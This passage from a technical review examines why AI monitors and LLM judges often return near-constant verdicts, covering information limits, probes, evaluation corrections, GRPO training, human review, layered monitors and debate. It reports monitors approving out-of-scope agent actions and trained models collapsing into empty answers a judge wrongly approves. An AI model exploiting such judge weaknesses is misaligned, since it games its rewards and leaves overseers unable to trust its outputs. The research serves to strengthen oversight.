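Larger models usually discriminate better when the input contains the information they need. In the retail test with one action in view, J was 0.28 for Qwen 2.5 14B, 0.67 for Qwen 2.5 72B and 0.95 for Claude Opus 4.8. With eight actions in view and no results, J was zero for all three. A stronger model also didn't help when the permission rules were missing. Codex's monitor approved 77 of 84 out-of-scope actions with its usual model and 82 with a stronger one.

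Claude Code was only an apparent exception. Its misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 when Yang, Zhou and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 5 with Claude Opus 5.5, but Opus refused all 197 requests that reached the second stage, and the software counts a refusal as a block. On 224 authorised actions from another set of tasks, false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

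## Is the fault in the input, the model or the way the verdict is given?

A judge with a nearly fixed verdict may lack the evidence it needs, as the monitors did when they had to approve eight actions without seeing any results. It may have the evidence but fail to work out the answer. Or it may separate good items from bad ones internally but still return the same verdict for both. These faults need different remedies. The first needs more evidence, while the third may need a new threshold.

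### How much can any judge get from its input?

In some cases no judge could do better than a fixed verdict. *The Oversight Gap* (Xin Xu, 2026) describes a limit that applies to every monitor, however capable. The limit depends on the *total-variation distance* (TV), which measures how much the monitor's inputs differ between good and bad cases. TV is 0 if every input is equally common among good and bad cases, and 1 if no input occurs in both.

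Take a monitor that sees only what kind of email an agent is about to send:

| What the monitor sees | Share of good cases | Share of bad cases | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain message to a colleague | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| Message with an attachment | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Message to an unknown address | 10% | 50% | 40 points |

TV is half the sum of the differences, here ½ × (0.4 + 0 + 0.4) = 0.4.

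To see why this limits the monitor, suppose it flags some set of inputs. J is then the share of bad cases in that set minus the share of good cases in it. Adding a kind of input to the set raises J only if that kind is more common among bad cases. The best set therefore contains the unknown addresses and leaves out the plain messages, which gives J = 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Attachments make no difference, because they add 30 points to both shares. The highest possible J is always equal to TV, and since balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2,

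balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + TV/2.

A monitor that decides partly at random can't beat this limit, because its J is an average of the values for fixed rules.

When TV = 0, every monitor has a J of zero and a balanced accuracy of 50%, which is no better than chance. The monitor's input then doesn't change the probability that an item is bad, so a fixed verdict does the least expected harm.

A fixed verdict can be the best choice even when the input carries some information. If 7.5% of emails are bad, a message to an unknown address still has only a 29% chance of being bad. Flagging it is worthwhile only if missing a bad email does at least 2.5 times as much harm as a false alarm. Otherwise the monitor should pass every email, even though its input would allow a J of 0.4.

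### Nine monitors and a 20-line program

Xu tested monitors on a service that holds several customers' data. A user asks for a personal detail, such as a delivery address, and the assistant gives one. The session is a leak if the detail belongs to another customer instead of the user. The monitor's only input is this exchange.

To make TV exactly 0, Xu drew two plausible values at random from the same list and tossed a coin to decide which was the user's own. To raise TV, Xu replaced the value in a chosen share of the leaks with one of the wrong kind, such as a blood group given as a delivery address. If 30% of the leaks are mismatched in this way, TV is 0.3.

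At TV = 0, the nine models scored about 50%, as any judge would. At TV = 1, every leak contained a mismatch, and a 20-line program that checked whether the value suited the request scored 100%. The models averaged only 60.9%, and the best reached 70%. Several gave nearly the same verdict throughout, no matter how many of the leaks were obvious.

Xu then told the models to check whether the value was of the right kind and block the session if it wasn't. For the seven models tested with and without this instruction, the average score rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, which closed 61% of the gap to a perfect score. At TV = 0 the instruction changed nothing, because the evidence was still missing.

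The original prompt asked whether the session was "safe to release" without describing what a leak might look like, and it left almost no room for reasoning before the verdict. A model could have detected the blood group but classified it as a harmless mistake. The added instruction explained both where to look and how to classify what the models found, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two they had lacked.

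Xu found no link between a model's general capability and its shortfall, but a test of nine models could detect only a strong link. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so the results may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

A score below the limit isn't always the monitor's fault either. In a control test, the leaked value was always one particular item from the correct list. TV was again 1, because anyone who knew which item it was could have caught every leak. The models had no information identifying that item, and they scored 49.8%.

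### When one run is not enough

When both values are plausible, the service can repeat the request with a different customer's data in the system. If the stated value changes, the answer depended on someone else's data.

Xu compared monitors that were given a real second run with monitors that had to imagine one. The comparison rule was to block the session if the values differed and approve it if they matched. All the figures are balanced accuracies.

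| What the monitor has | Without the comparison rule | With the comparison rule |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 50.5% | 50.4% (imagines the second run) |
| A real second run | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The user's true stored value (six models) | 68.2% | 100% |

Imagining the second run didn't help because the models had nothing to base it on. The imagined value matched the real one only 1.2% of the time. Usually the model repeated the value it had just seen, found that the two "runs" agreed and approved the session. When it invented a different value, it blocked the session only 15% of the time, although the rule required it to block.

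The right answer on a single run would have been that the monitor couldn't tell. When Xu offered that option, the models chose it only 12.6% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B approved 98% of the leaks, while Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of the good sessions. The same lack of evidence can therefore lead one model to lean strongly toward approving and another toward blocking.

A second run is hard to compare with the first because assistants reword their answers, so a monitor has to decide which differences matter. Xu tested this with leaks in a detail that the user hadn't asked about. Monitors that compared only the requested detail caught 1.4% of these leaks and flagged 0.9% of the good sessions. Monitors that compared everything caught 90.4% of the leaks but flagged 75.7% of the good sessions. J was about 0.01 for the narrow comparison and only 0.15 for the broad one.

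The remedy also varies between models and tasks. Xu repeated the test on sycophancy. Monitors scored 49.6% when they saw a single conversation, which can't show whether the assistant would also have agreed with the opposite opinion. They averaged 83.9% when given the comparison rule and a second conversation in which the user took the opposite view, but GPT-4o mini stayed at 50%.

Asking a model whether the input is sufficient is not a reliable check. Xu's first version of the test used hand-written values, and two leading models judged all 40 items impossible to decide from one run. But the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, so a monitor could have beaten chance with that clue alone. Monitors given the true stored value scored 90% on that version and 68.2% after Xu removed the clue, which suggests that they had relied partly on it.

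### Judges with and without the source

An experimenter can add the missing material to a judge's input and measure the change, even if the input, like most, was not built to have a known TV. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* did this with 1,100 claims that people had checked against source documents. Three judges, whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, assessed each claim with and without its document. Balanced accuracy was at most 0.587 (J = 0.17) without the documents and at least 0.775 (J = 0.55) with them.

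In one example from the study, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An assistant replied that the retrieved passages didn't contain the answer, although one of them gave a price per square foot. A judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. The judge flagged the reply once it could also read the passages.

Missing material can lead a judge to reject rather than approve. When Gemini 2.5 Flash checked sentences from news summaries without the article, it flagged 93% of the wrong sentences and 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged 84% and 31%, respectively. J rose from 0.13 to 0.54 entirely because false alarms fell.

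The added material has to be the right kind. In the news test, adding a correct summary written by a person to the article raised the false-alarm rate from 31% to 70%. The researchers suggest that the judge treated anything the summary left out as unsupported. On questions with a single correct answer, a reference answer helped more than the source did, with a balanced accuracy of 0.919 against 0.852. A source document from a different item was worse than no document on one measure, raising false alarms per correct answer from 12.4 to 20.9.

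The judge also doesn't need the full source. In one test, it saw only the three source sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the source. It found 98% as many errors as it did with the full text, but raised slightly more false alarms.

These results don't set a limit on what a judge can do without the source, because the study compared only three judges, and a judge that knows a fact can recognise a false claim unaided. The source helped much less in some tasks. On dialogues, it raised balanced accuracy only from 0.614 to 0.639. In such cases the evidence is present, so the fault must lie in how the model uses it or how it gives its verdict.

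### Does the score contain more than the verdict?

Before a model writes "YES" or "NO", it assigns a probability to each. The difference between their logarithms is the *margin*:

margin = log p(YES) − log p(NO).

If the model always writes the likelier word, it answers "YES" whenever the margin is above zero, so the margin can vary widely without changing the verdict.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found an extreme case in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half of the conclusions had a small change that made them wrong. The model answered "YES" every time, but its margin for "YES" was usually higher when the conclusion was valid, with an AUC of 0.887. Raising the threshold from 0 to about 2.9 increased accuracy from 50% to 81%. The researchers fitted this threshold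 on 29 logical structures and tested it on a thirtieth, repeating this for each structure.

Adding four worked examples to the prompt had almost the same effect, with an accuracy of 81.4%. The examples left the ranking of the conclusions largely unchanged but lowered their margins, so about half fell below zero.

The right threshold depends on the prompt. When the researchers applied a threshold set on one prompt to a differently worded one, accuracy ranged from 63% to 83%. Accuracy was only 55.9% when they calibrated on content-free text, as others had done with "N/A".

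The words used for the verdict also matter. In one set-up, a larger Qwen model ranked the conclusions almost exactly backwards (AUC 0.03) when the verdicts were "A" and "B" instead of "YES" and "NO", and changing the threshold cannot correct that. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) found that swapping which letter meant "true" had a large effect on the scores, and therefore assigned the letters at random.

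Reading the margin can also avoid a fault in the written reply. Qwen3-8B left out both verdict words in 113 of its 1,200 replies, which reduced its accuracy to 84.8%. Using the margin with a fitted threshold instead gave 94.2%.

This method often isn't available. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) reports that seven of the nine models it tested, and most commercial services, don't reveal these probabilities. In the two models that did, 65% to 94% of the scores were above 0.99, which leaves little room for a useful threshold. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) kept the default threshold because its Gemma and Llama models gave nearly all-or-nothing verdicts. The margin is also less informative when a judge reasons in writing first, because the reasoning has usually settled the verdict before the model writes it.

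A follow-up question can sometimes reveal the same thing without any probabilities. In *Cherry-pick Override* (Haoran Xu, 2026), judges could label a claim as supported, refuted, lacking evidence or subject to conflicting evidence. On 150 claims with conflicting evidence, four judges chose "supported" or "refuted" between 21% and 48% of the time. When asked in a separate conversation whether the evidence pointed both ways, two of the judges said yes for about two thirds of the claims they had got wrong in this way, but for fewer than 12% of the claims where a one-sided verdict was correct. So these two judges could often recognise the conflict even though their verdicts had not reflected it.

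### What do probes show?

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict labels from a model's activations. They run the model on labelled items, record its activations and train the probe on them, without changing the model. If the probe then predicts the labels of new items well, the activations contain information related to the right verdict.

Villuri and colleagues compared the probe with the margin to locate the fault. Qwen3-0.6B answered "YES" to every item in these three tasks. In the maze tasks, it read a list of moves on a grid and had to say whether a stated final position was correct.

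| Task | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical conclusions | 0.89 | 0.96 | Mostly the threshold |
| Mazes with 2 to 3 moves | 0.59 | 0.70 | Mostly the model, with some information lost before the verdict |
| Mazes with 4 to 6 moves | 0.54 | 0.58 | The model |

The moves determine the final position, so the input was enough to work out the answer in every maze. On the longer mazes, the model apparently didn't work it out, which left little for a new threshold or a probe to recover. A more complex probe might have found something this simple one missed.

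*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 judges that compare two answers, using the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse answer looks better on the surface. The judges' verdicts agreed with the human labels 45.6% of the time, even after the researchers averaged over both orders of the answers. Probes on the same judges' activations agreed with the labels 84.6% of the time.

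That comparison favours the probes, because they were trained on labelled examples from this benchmark, while the model gave its verdicts without such training. On this benchmark the shorter answer is usually the better one, and a classifier that used only length scored 79.9%. When the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features, the probes scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. The activations therefore contained more than surface cues, but the advantage was much smaller than it first appeared.

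Probes also helped little on most other benchmarks. Compared with verdicts averaged over both orders, a simpler probe gained 30 points on LLMBar and 16 on RewardBench 2, but at most 5 on each of the other six benchmarks. On two tasks where judges scored one answer at a time, reading the activations gave no clear advantage.

Even if a probe passes these checks, the judge may not have used the information. Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish three claims: that a probe can read the information, that the activations influence the verdict, and that the judge relied on that particular information. They found evidence for the first two. For example, copying in activations from a run with the answers swapped could change the verdict when done from about the middle of the network onwards. The third claim remains open because the activations contain many things at once, and the part that changed the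 verdict may not be the part the probe read.

A probe may also measure something other than what its name suggests. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, looked at cases where a model rejected its own correct answer or endorsed its own wrong one. In all eight tests that applied a probe to a new subject, probes fitted to separate correct answers from incorrect ones tended to score the endorsed wrong answers higher than the rejected correct ones. The probes had apparently learned to detect whether the model endorsed its answer, which usually matches whether the answer is correct. In the logic task, a probe still reached 0.82 when the model was given only the conclusions, without their premises, so part of its success came from how plausible a conclusion sounded.

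Probes can still be useful where developers have labelled examples of the exact task. Gulati and Wunder had three models judge their own answers to maths problems, then sent the 5% of answers with the lowest scores for review. Ranking answers by a probe's score found 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points more of the errors than ranking them by the probability of "YES". But every probe got worse when they tested it on a different maths dataset, with different numerical precision and reply limits. The probability of "YES", which needs no training, then did better than the probes in five of six comparisons.

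### A diagnostic order

Starting with the input makes sense because no later step can supply evidence the input lacks. The TV limit also applies to graded scores and probes, since the model computes both from the same input.

1. **Check the input.** Give the judge everything a careful person would need for the verdict, together with explicit instructions for using it, and measure J on labelled items. Adding one thing at a time can mislead. In Xu's test, the comparison rule alone gained nothing and the second run alone gained 15 points, but the two together gained 40. If J rises, remove the extra material and keep the instructions. If J then collapses, the original input was insufficient.
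2. **Check the instructions.** Restore the material and remove the added instructions. If J falls, the judge had the evidence but needed to be told what to compare or what counts as bad.
3. **Check the graded score.** If J stays low even with full evidence and clear instructions, calculate the AUC of the margin or of a rating. A high AUC points to the threshold, which the developer can refit on separate items with the same prompt. Where no useful score is available, a narrower follow-up question may show whether the judge can recognise the fault.
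4. **Check the internals.** This step requires access to the activations and enough labelled items to train a probe. The probe has to beat both the margin and simple rules such as "pick the shorter answer", on items it wasn't trained on. If it does, the developer can use it as a second score for that task. If it stays near chance although the input is sufficient, the model probably can't make the distinction, and the task needs a stronger model or, as with the misplaced blood group, a short conventional program.

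## What do fixed verdicts do to oversight pipelines?

The harm from a fixed verdict depends on how the pipeline uses it. An evaluator averages verdicts into a score, a training algorithm turns them into rewards, and a safety team uses them to decide which actions to read. Many of the effects can be calculated from the judge's two error rates, and researchers have also measured the effects on training and debate.

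Most of the examples below use a lenient grader with roughly the error rates that Jain and colleagues found for a typical model. It approves 96% of good answers and 75% of bad ones, so its catch rate is 25%, its false-alarm rate is 4% and its J is 0.21.

### Evaluation: different systems get similar scores

Suppose 90% of system A's answers are good and 70% of system B's are. The lenient grader approves

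A: 0.90 × 96% + 0.10 × 75% = 93.9%

B: 0.70 × 96% + 0.30 × 75% = 89.7%.

The true gap of 20 points has shrunk to 4.2. If g is the share of good answers, then

share approved = (1 − catch rate) + J × g,

so the grader multiplies every true gap by J. At J = 0 all systems get the same score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the extreme case of a judge that approves everything and reports 100% for every system.

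Jain and colleagues corrected their judges' scores with a formula that reverses this shrinkage: g = (share approved − 1 + catch rate) / J. It is called the *Rogan-Gladen correction*, after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For system A, it gives (0.939 − 0.75) / 0.21 = 0.90.

The correction needs the judge's error rates, which evaluators estimate from a *calibration set* of answers that people have also labelled. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected share:

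variance ≈ [a(1 − a)/n + (1 − g)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + g² × f(1 − f)/m₁] / J².

Here a is the share of n test answers that were approved, c is the catch rate measured on m₀ bad calibration answers, and f is the false-alarm rate measured on m₁ good ones. Because J² is in the denominator, halving J quadruples the variance if the numerator stays the same.

This is a serious problem for the lenient grader. With 1,000 test answers from system A and 200 calibration answers (180 good and 20 bad), the corrected share is 90%, with a margin of error of about 17 points. The 200 human labels alone would give a margin of about 4 points, so the evaluator would do better to ignore the grader.

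*Prediction-powered inference* avoids this by starting from the human labels:

g = share good in calibration set + λ × (share approved in test set − share approved in calibration set).

The weight λ that minimises the variance is proportional to J, so a constant judge gets no weight and the estimate uses only the human labels. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this method has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples. In the example, it narrows the margin from 4.2 points to 4.0, so the grader's 1,000 verdicts add very little precision to the estimate but do not make it worse.

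### When two systems share one calibration set

The Rogan-Gladen correction stays valid when the share of good answers changes, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. An evaluator could therefore label one system's answers and use the resulting error rates to correct every other system's score.

But a judge's error rates can differ between systems. Suppose two systems each give 80% good answers, and the lenient grader wrongly rejects 4% of the first system's good answers and 9% of the second's. If the evaluator corrects both scores with the first system's error rates, the second system appears to give only 61% good answers. A 5-point difference in false alarm rates has created a 19-point gap between equally good systems. With a J of 0.8, the gap would be 5 points.

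*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports this error in real data. Mistral Large judged answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The judge's J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Gemma was in fact 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
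| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared calibration set | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibration sets | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, separate sets | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw verdicts put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction more than doubled the error. Separate calibration sets removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to use. Prediction-powered inference put the right model ahead, but its estimated lead was too large.

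Sharing one correction between two models can misstate the gap between them even when the judge's J is similar for both. On maths questions, J did not differ significantly between the two models. Their true accuracies were 0.3 points apart, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

### Selection: best-of-N becomes a random draw

In *best-of-N* selection, a model writes N answers and a judge picks the one to keep. If the judge only approves or rejects, the software chooses at random among the approved answers. A constant judge approves all N answers or none, so the software picks at random from all N, and generating the extra answers doesn't improve the result.

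The lenient grader does only slightly better. If half of the answers are good, the chance that an approved one is good is

0.5 × 0.96 / (0.5 × 0.96 + 0.5 × 0.75) = 56%.

| Judge | Chance that the chosen answer is good, N = 8 |
|---|---|
| Constant | 50% |
| Lenient grader (J = 0.21) | 56% |
| 90% catch rate, 10% false alarms (J = 0.8) | 90% |
| Perfect | 99.6% |

Writing more answers doesn't help much, because the lenient grader's figure stays at 56% however large N becomes. Graded scores can do better if the highest ones are reliable. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, cites a theoretical result that the best achievable accuracy depends on the part of the ROC curve where wrong approvals are rarest. A judge that gives top marks to most answers has no cutoff strict enough to make wrong approvals rare.

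Ties also give small biases more influence. If a judge gives eight answers nearly the same score but rates longer ones slightly higher, best-of-N will usually return one of the longest.

### Training: equal rewards teach nothing

*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) is a common method for training a model on a judge's verdicts. The model writes several answers to one question and the judge gives each a reward. The algorithm then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

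advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. When all the rewards in a group are equal, the advantage formula divides zero by zero. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *SCOPE-RL* that standard software then sets every advantage to zero, so the rewards from that group do not change the model.

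This happens with a perfect judge too, when a group's answers are all good or all bad. A lenient judge also causes it in groups from which the model could have learned. Take a group of four good and four bad answers. The lenient grader approves all eight with probability 0.96⁴ × 0.75⁴, or about 27%. The other possible outcomes follow from the same rates:

| Verdicts on four good and four bad answers | Probability |
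|---|---|
| More good answers approved than bad | 62% |
| All eight approved | 27% |
| Equal numbers approved, but not all | 6% |
| More bad answers approved than good | 5% |

The loss increases as the model improves. When a group contains seven good answers and one bad one, the grader approves all eight 56% of the time, and the remaining fault usually goes uncorrected.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived an equation for the average effect. If p is the model's probability of giving a bad answer, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards, then

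rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)².

Everything except J is positive, so bad answers become rarer if J is above zero and more common if it is below. At J = 0, the model drifts without improving. When half of the answers are bad, J/σ is 2 for a perfect judge and about 0.60 for the lenient grader, so the model learns about 30% as fast with the lenient grader as with a perfect judge.

In this equation, a weak judge with a positive J slows training but doesn't change where it ends up. The researchers tested this prediction by training a small model on Python tasks with deliberately corrupted rewards. The model improved when J was positive and got worse when it was negative. But real training has a fixed length, so slower learning produces a worse model. Gupta and Joshi report a final score of 20.8 with correct rewards in these experiments. With J at 0.3, the score was 16.0 when most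 errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong approvals.

### Random errors and errors a model can learn to cause

The equation assumes that the judge's errors are random. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the effect on training depends less on how often a judge errs than on whether the model can learn to cause the error. In one study they review, the experimenters reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which gives a J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a maths benchmark, compared with 75.9% when all rewards were correct. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with 30% of the rewards reversed.

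Errors that the model could cause did far more damage. In another study, a checker wrongly rewarded arithmetic answers that contained the word "python", and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. Training with real AI judges has also failed this way. Five of ten runs in one set on maths problems collapsed, mostly because the model learned to return empty answers that the judge approved.

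A nearly constant judge can cause such a collapse through GRPO, but a perfectly constant one can't, because it never rewards one answer more than another. If seven answers in a group of eight get a reward of 0 and one gets 1, the exception has an advantage of 2.65. The advantage is the same if the seven get 0.90 and the exception gets 0.91, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes the scale. Whatever prompts the judge's rare exceptions therefore has a large influence on training. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out this division.

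A judge's verdicts can also become more fixed as the answers get better. Gupta and Joshi report that the catch rate of one judge without reference answers fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers got stronger. An audit before training could miss this, because its test answers come from a weaker model.

### A judge that gave nearly everything full marks

Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, report an experiment with a nearly constant judge in training. One model, the planner, wrote a plan for a programming task. A second model, which did not change during training, used the plan to write the program. The planner's reward was

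½ × test result + ½ × quality score × uplift,

where the test result is 1 if the program passes, and uplift is how much the plan raises the second model's success rate compared with having no plan.

The paper proves what happens if the quality score is always the same number, c. The expected reward is then

½(1 + c) × success rate with the plan − ½c × success rate without a plan.

The second term is the same for every plan in a group, so GRPO removes it by subtracting the group mean. GRPO then removes the factor ½(1 + c) by dividing by the standard deviation. The judge therefore adds nothing, and the reward ranks the plans exactly as the tests alone would.

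The researchers first asked Qwen2.5-7B to score 600 logged plans against a written rubric, and it gave full marks to 573 of them. They also tried a reward model they had trained on groups of plans, each with one sound plan and several versions with planted faults.

| Reward used in training | Average pass rate on four code benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 50.5% |
| Tests only | 52.3% |
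| Tests and the prompted judge | 51.5% |
| Tests and the trained reward model | 54.9% |

The prompted judge was no better than no judge, as the proof predicts. Its result was 0.7 points lower, a difference that could easily be chance. The plans had no human labels, so the 573 perfect scores do not by themselves show that the judge was wrong. The trained model's better result suggests that the plans did differ in ways the judge missed.

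The tests limited the damage here because they still provided a useful reward when the judge did not. If the judge had been the only source of reward, the model would have had almost nothing to learn from.

### Review: how many flags are real?

Many pipelines send flagged actions to a human reviewer. The reviewer's workload depends heavily on the base rate of dangerous actions, which is usually low. The table uses a hypothetical 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous.

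| Monitor | Flags | Bad actions among them | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% |
| Flags 10% at random | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 90% catch rate, 10% false alarms | 1,008 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 90% catch rate, 0.1% false alarms | 19 | 9 | 47% |

With a J of zero, a flagged action is no more likely to be bad than any other, so the flags don't help the reviewer decide where to look. Even the third monitor, with a J of 0.8, produces about 112 flags for every real problem it catches. At one minute per flag, its 1,008 flags would take a reviewer almost 17 hours.

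For this purpose, the ratio of the two rates matters more than their difference:

odds that a flagged action is bad = odds before the flag × (catch rate / false-alarm rate).

The last two monitors in the table have J values of 0.8 and 0.9, but their ratios are 9 and 900. The second stage of Claude Code's monitor raised the ratio by removing most of the false alarms, though it hardly changed J. If one action in 1,000 were bad, one flag in 92 would be right after the first stage and about one in six after the second.

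Frequent false alarms may also make the reviewer's own verdicts more fixed. Someone who finds 111 harmless actions for every dangerous one has good reason to expect the next to be harmless too. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment caught fewer dangerous commands after approving many routine ones, though no monitor had flagged those requests. If the monitor instead passes nearly everything, the reviewer never sees most of the bad actions.

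### Layers: does another judge help?

Developers often use several monitors so that one can catch what another misses. If two monitors each catch 80% of bad actions and their errors are independent, together they miss only 4%. If one of them passes every action, the pair misses 20%, the same as the working monitor alone.

A layer that flags at random makes the system worse. Suppose it flags a share q of all actions, and a flag from either monitor stops an action. The combined rates are then

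catch rate = c + (1 − c)q

false-alarm rate = f + (1 − f)q,

and the combined J is (1 − q) × (c − f). If the system stops an action only when both monitors flag it, the combined J is q × (c − f). Neither rule can raise J above that of the working monitor.

Monitors that do respond to the content can still make the same errors as each other. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models, used as judges, provided about as much information as two independent votes. The usual formula for the effective number of independent votes, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), implies a correlation (ρ) of about 0.44 between their errors. Majority voting barely helped Jain and colleagues' judges because their errors were also correlated.

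Not every way of combining judges counts a constant one as a vote. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, describe a system in which several overseers score each action an agent could take, as well as a safe fallback such as doing nothing. The system gives each action a penalty:

penalty = sum over overseers of |score for the action − score for the fallback|.

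The agent chooses the action that maximizes its own score minus λ times the penalty. After a harmful outcome, the system raises λ, which makes the agent more cautious.

An overseer that gives everything the same score k adds |k − k| = 0 to the penalty, so it can't outvote the others, however high k is. But if all the overseers are constant, every penalty is zero and raising λ has no effect. The system can therefore force the agent back to the fallback only if at least one overseer scores the harmful action differently from the fallback. The paper's experiments reached their target rates of harm with overseers whose scores varied.

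### Debate with weak judges

*Scalable oversight* is the attempt to supervise AI systems with weaker or cheaper overseers. In one method, debate, models argue about an answer before a weaker judge decides whether to accept it. If the judge tends to approve, a critic might raise objections that the judge would otherwise miss.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. A strong model proposed a solution and argued for it. The same model also acted as a critic, which could agree or disagree, and a weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, called *consultancy*, the judge saw only the proposer's solution and argument.

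The researchers measured the judges by *macro-F1*, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions. They avoided accuracy because a judge can score well on it by defaulting to one verdict. A judge that approves everything gets an F1 score of zero for incorrect solutions, which make up half of the macro-F1.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points of macro-F1 |
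|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three pairings where debate helped, it cut wrong approvals by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points and left the rate of wrong rejections roughly unchanged. Simply applying a stricter threshold would normally have increased wrong rejections, so the judges had become better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In consultancy on the puzzles, by contrast, the proposer's explanation helped judges recognise correct solutions but also led them to approve more incorrect ones.

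Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for a gain. The critic must be better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge must check the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Neither condition held in the two pairings without a gain. For example, gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the reviewed correct verdicts when it heard only the proposer, but in 16% to 31% when it also heard a critic. This explanation is a plausible hypothesis, but it is based on five pairings, and the stronger models could have done better for other reasons.

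Most of the critics' errors were approvals of wrong solutions, especially on the puzzles, and few were invented objections. Where debate helped, the judges' scores were within 3 points of the critics' scores, so the critics' ability largely limited how well the judges could do. A critic that approved every solution would give the judge no information about which ones were wrong.

Letting both sides reply to each other changed few verdicts and brought no measurable gain over a single critique. On the programming problems, adding a second independent advocate did not close the gap with debate. Judges who made mistakes on the puzzles had usually accepted the proposer's way of looking at the problem, and more advocacy doesn't supply a different one.

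The experiment measured the accuracy of the verdicts and did not train a model on them. Fewer wrong approvals should make the verdicts a better reward, but a model in training might still find arguments that both the critic and the judge accept.

### Human overseers and confirmation bias

People can also accept an AI system's answer too readily. *Confirmation bias* is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes, and an overseer who knows that a system is usually right starts out expecting its answer to be right.

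In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people difficult two-option questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. The participants knew the model was usually right, and they could question it before answering. Half first read the model's arguments for both options. This improved their accuracy on questions the model got wrong but gave no overall advantage.

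Accuracy is a poor measure of oversight here, because someone who always accepted GPT-4's answer would be right 75% of the time. It can also hide an improvement, because right answers are three times as common as wrong ones. If reading both sides raised the catch rate by 3 points and the false alarm rate by 1 point, J would rise by 2 points but accuracy would stay the same. The participants may therefore have become better at telling right answers from wrong even though their overall accuracy didn't improve.

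In a second study, participants checked GPT-4's longer answers by searching online, and half also had guidance from the model on what to look for. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. A pipeline that uses a reviewer's confidence as evidence could therefore accept approvals that needed another check.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had done better than people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. The researchers suggest that many participants succeeded by giving their own answer when they knew it and accepting the model's when they didn't. That strategy works while people know things the model doesn't, but it doesn't let them catch the model's errors on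 questions they can't answer themselves.

### Chains of oversight

In *nested oversight*, a trusted model checks a stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Joshua Engels and colleagues modelled this in 2025 with four games, including debate and a search for hidden backdoors in code. They treated the chance of successful oversight as a function of the skill gap between the overseer and the system it oversees. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate had the highest success rate at a given skill gap, and every method did worse as the overseen system got stronger.

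Forecasting oversight from a judge's general skill assumes that a more skilled judge oversees better. If the judge's verdict is fixed, more general skill won't improve its oversight unless the verdict also starts to depend on the input. Otherwise, the forecast would be too optimistic.

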